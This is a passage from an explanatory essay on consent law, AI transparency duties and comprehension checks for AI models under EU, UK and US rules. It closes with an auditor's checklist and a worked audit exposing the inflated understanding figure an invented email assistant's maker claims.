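Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company must be able to demonstrate it. As Ma and colleagues point out, the company has to prove the act of consenting, not the person's understanding. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, advises online companies on which records to keep. According to the National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While German Federal Supreme Court Follows*, these include information on the session, documentation of the consent screens used at the time, and a copy of what the person saw. Marta's pharmacy logged her account, the time and the version of the notice,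 so it has most of what the Board recommends.

Consent must also be informed, so an average person must be able to understand the request. If the company hides the important parts in its general terms, the consent is invalid. The board's guidance includes an example of a company that shows its request to panels of customers, asks what they understood, keeps testing until the panels find it clear, and files the report. This is the group test described earlier, which the guidance offers as one way to show that the information was clear. A company can skip it, but one with such a report can answer a complaint much better than one with only a log.

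Companies often don't rely on consent. The invented chatbot trains on Dev's chats unless he turns a switch off, and under the GDPR, leaving the switch on is not consent. In Europe, its builders would need another legal ground, such as the company's "legitimate interests". They would then have to inform Dev and let him object, but they wouldn't have to prove that he had agreed.

Consent must also come from the person the data is about. The hospital letter is about Marta's father, so her click could not count as his consent, however well she understood the notice.

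The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection and privacy rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the proposal was heading into negotiations with the other EU institutions, so the existing text still applies.

### The AI Act's notices, instructions and literacy duty

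Since 2 August 2026, companies that supply chatbots in the EU have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the aim is to help people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions isn't, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or stating that it "uses LLMs". For sensitive uses such as health advice, the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary.

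The purpose is close to appropriate reliance, but the duty covers only one fact, that the user is dealing with a machine. Marta already knew that. She believed nobody could read the letter because the assistant was a computer, so a banner telling her it was a computer would not have corrected her. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner with almost the wording the law calls for and found no detectable effect on the chatbot's influence. The notice may still stop people from mistaking a machine for a person, which their experiment did not measure.

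The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to come with instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". Deployers are the organizations that use a system, not their customers. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limits and foreseeable risks. The article gives no method for showing that they are comprehensible. EU law has long required user testing of medicine leaflets, and a company that wants to be sure of complying could borrow that method.

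The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but now they must "take measures to support" that literacy and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers had heard that the stricter duty burdened smaller companies. Both versions cover the pharmacy's own staff and anyone who runs the assistant on its behalf, but not Marta.

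### Clicking through in the United States

US contract law judges agreement by what a person outwardly does. Blasie (2024) explains in *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable* that what matters about a signature is whether the other side could reasonably rely on it. A "duty to read" puts the risk of not reading on the signer, and not knowing the contract's language is generally no defense. In one case Blasie cites, a court told a man who could not read a release at a junkyard that he could have asked someone to translate it.

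Conspicuous notice that terms exist plus a click is enough to bind a user online, according to Frischmann. When a site's owner claims that its terms bind people who merely browse it, the outcome often depends on whether those people had sufficient notice of them. Marta's click would therefore probably bind her to the pharmacy's terms, even though her answers on the phone showed that she had misunderstood them.

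Understanding does matter in exceptional cases. Blasie notes that no agreement exists if the seller knows that the customer cannot understand the contract, for example because of drunkenness or mental illness. State and federal bodies have also passed more than 500 plain-language laws, but Blasie considers most of them too weak to be effective.

### Two regulators that look for understanding

Since July 2023, the UK's Consumer Duty has applied to financial products on sale. It requires firms to communicate so that retail customers can make informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must test communications before sending them and monitor how they work in practice. The Duty covers a bank that offers its customers an AI assistant, but not a general chatbot company outside financial regulation.

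Of the general rules, this one is closest to what a comprehension check measures, but it has two weaknesses. It requires testing only "where appropriate", so a firm has to justify which messages it tests. And under the rules, staff dealing with a customer one to one should ask, again where appropriate, whether the customer understands, which is the question AHRQ warns clinicians against.

In the US, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends labeling that tells users the device contains AI, what its inputs and outputs are, how well it performs and where it is known to fail. It also suggests usability testing to show that users can find and understand this information. The agency's 2016 guidance on testing devices with users recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users and concentrates on tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm.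 As with medicine leaflets, a test of that size can find common faults but can't reliably show what percentage of users understand.

The guidance does not bind manufacturers, though a company that ignores it has to persuade the agency some other way. It also covers only medical devices. Whether the pharmacy's assistant counts as one would depend largely on what the company says the assistant is for.

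### Should the company have to prove comprehension?

Frischmann and his co-authors would replace these rules with demonstrably informed consent, which puts the burden of proof on the company. Their best argument is that the company writes the terms, designs the screen and holds the data, yet loses nothing when users are confused under a rule that accepts clicks. Companies also know how to test what people take in. Blasie, drawing on the legal scholar Lauren Willis, recounts that AT&T tested the envelope, cover letter and contract for a new arbitration clause to ensure that customers would not read it. A duty to prove understanding would give companies a reason to use the same skills to help users understand.

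Frischmann also argues that freedom of contract requires freedom from contract, because people now enter written contracts over everyday matters that never used to need them. On that view, the time a check takes is partly a benefit, because a company whose recipe chatbot had to spend a minute checking that each user understood every important term would ask users to agree to fewer terms.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the best-known sceptics of mandatory disclosure, think it asks too much of people. Everyone faces far more disclosures than they could study, most people lack the background to use them, and the effort is rarely worthwhile for any one purchase. A 2022 restatement of US consumer contract law also doubts that stricter rules on assent would benefit consumers much.

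This objection is strongest when it concerns understanding rather than time. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the median parent took 162 seconds to get through the paced policy and its quiz. At that pace, 50 services would take two and a quarter hours, which is tolerable. But only 30.6% of parents in that group passed the first time, so at that rate a person would understand the terms of about 15 of the 50 services. More screens of the same kind would not help with the other 35.

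Sceptics who would rather regulate products can point to the EU ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. If a system isn't meant for this but could foreseeably be used for it, the supplier must have reasonable safeguards to prevent that use. The ban protects the person in the picture without requiring them to have read or understood anything.

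The other side replies that the proposed standard covers only consequential terms, which would leave out several of the questions those parents failed. Product rules also decide questions on which people reasonably disagree. For example, some users are happy for a company to train on their chats, and a ban would overrule them.

Blasie proposes a middle option, a US statute requiring consumer contracts to be understandable to the average intended customer. People would need a real opportunity to understand, whether or not they took it. Willis has suggested judging firms by whether enough of their customers understand the key facts, which a regulator could measure on a sample instead of quizzing everyone. Willis's approach is the easiest to defend.

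The two camps are partly arguing about different facts. A protective default can make some facts harmless, such as the use of chats for training, and a rule requiring that default covers everyone, including people who would fail any test of understanding. A default can't do this for answers that sound certain but are wrong, so users have to know that such answers occur, and it's reasonable to expect the company to show that most users do.

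### A passed quiz as evidence against the user

Suppose Marta passes the pharmacy's quiz, then follows the assistant's wrong answer about a dose, and her father ends up in hospital. The pharmacy's lawyer could use her quiz record to argue that she knew the assistant could be wrong and that the harm was entirely her own fault. But she may have passed by guessing.

Defenders of the quiz can answer that companies already keep a worse record of what customers understand. Many contracts state, as Blasie notes, that the parties have read and understood them, whether or not they have. A quiz record at least shows some failures. If the pharmacy let Marta ask about doses after two wrong answers, her lawyer could use the record to show that the pharmacy knew she had misunderstood. The lawyer might also ask a court to extend the rule about customers who the seller knows cannot understand to cover her,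 though the court might well refuse.

Where a click already binds the user, a company that adds a quiz gains little in contract law and creates evidence of its users' confusion, so its lawyers may advise against it. Comprehension checks are therefore unlikely to spread very far without a legal duty or some legal benefit.

A law could let a company use a passed check as proof that the user consented to a use of their data, which would give the company a reason to run the check. The law could also bar the company from using the pass as a defense when a wrong answer from the AI system injures someone. Until there is such a law, the company can put the same limit in its own terms, and an auditor can look for it.

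### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor, a journalist or a customer's procurement team may hear the claim that "our users understand". These nine requests cover most of the ways that claim can mislead.

| Item | Ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The list of facts tested, and the user decision that each would change | Questions about the company or its features |
| Format | Every question, with its options and marking rules | Self-ratings, or right answers that stand out |
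| Sample | How many people took part and how the company found them | Staff, fans or an online panel standing in for all users |
| Pass mark | The reason for it, and which facts a person can miss and still pass | A total score with no required items |
| First-attempt rate | Results before any correction or retake, for each fact | Only a final pass rate |
| Drop-outs | How many people started and where they left | Percentages of those who finished |
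| Delayed retest | Results on new questions a week or more later, with the reply rate | Same-day results only |
| Literacy and language | Separate results and the number of people in each group | One overall average |
| Changes after failures | What the company rewrote and how the next round went | Easier questions and the same notice |

### One company's report

Tern is an invented assistant that reads and sends email for its users. Its maker announces that "94% of our users understand how Tern works". The auditor asks for the data behind the claim and receives these figures for everyone who reached the sign-up check in March.

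| | English | Spanish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the check | 14,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Finished it | 9,600 | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| Passed at the first attempt | 6,336 | 1,104 | 7,440 |
| Passed in the end | 9,216 | 2,064 | 11,280 |

The 94% is the 11,280 people who passed divided by the 12,000 who finished. It leaves out the 8,000 people who never finished, and it includes 3,840 who passed only after seeing the right answers and retaking the same quiz, which they could do as often as they liked. 62% of finishers passed on the first attempt.

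The drop-outs make even that figure uncertain. The first-attempt pass rate among everyone who started could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the drop-outs would have passed, to 77%, if all of them would have. Some probably left because they had lost interest in Tern, so neither extreme is likely. But 60% of the Spanish speakers left, compared with 31% of the English speakers, which suggests that something was wrong with the Spanish version. Among those who finished, 46% of Spanish speakers passed the first time, compared with 66% of English speakers. The company translated the quiz without interviewing any Spanish speakers, and it did not measure literacy in either language.

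The questions are weaker still. There are six, each with four options, and users need four correct answers to pass. Two ask who makes Tern and how many languages it handles, and nearly everyone gets those right. A user who does needs only two of the four questions that matter, and would pass 26% of the time by guessing on those four.

One of the four asks whether Tern can send an email without checking with the user first. It can, and 58% of finishers knew this at the first attempt. Of those who got it wrong, 1,860 still passed, so the software never corrected them. They now have an assistant that can write to their employer or landlord, and they believe it will ask first. This is the most important finding in the audit, and the headline figure doesn't show it.

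A month later the company sent a new question about the same fact to 400 people who had passed. Of the 120 who replied, 78 (65%) were right. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 56% to 73%, but it accounts only for chance, not for the 280 people who didn't reply. Depending on how they would have answered, the share of all 400 who would have been right could be from 20% to 90%. The company deserves some credit for using a new question.

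Under "changes after failures", the company reports that correct answers about hidden instructions in attachments rose from 51% in February to 83% in March. The notice was identical in both months, but the company had replaced the wrong answer options that users chose most often, so the auditor should disregard the gain.

The auditor can't certify the 94%. The figures would support this statement: "Of the 12,000 people who finished our check in March, 62% passed at the first attempt, and 58% knew that Tern can send email without asking." The company should change the product before it rewrites the notice. If Tern asked for approval by default before sending anything, the 1,860 people would be right.
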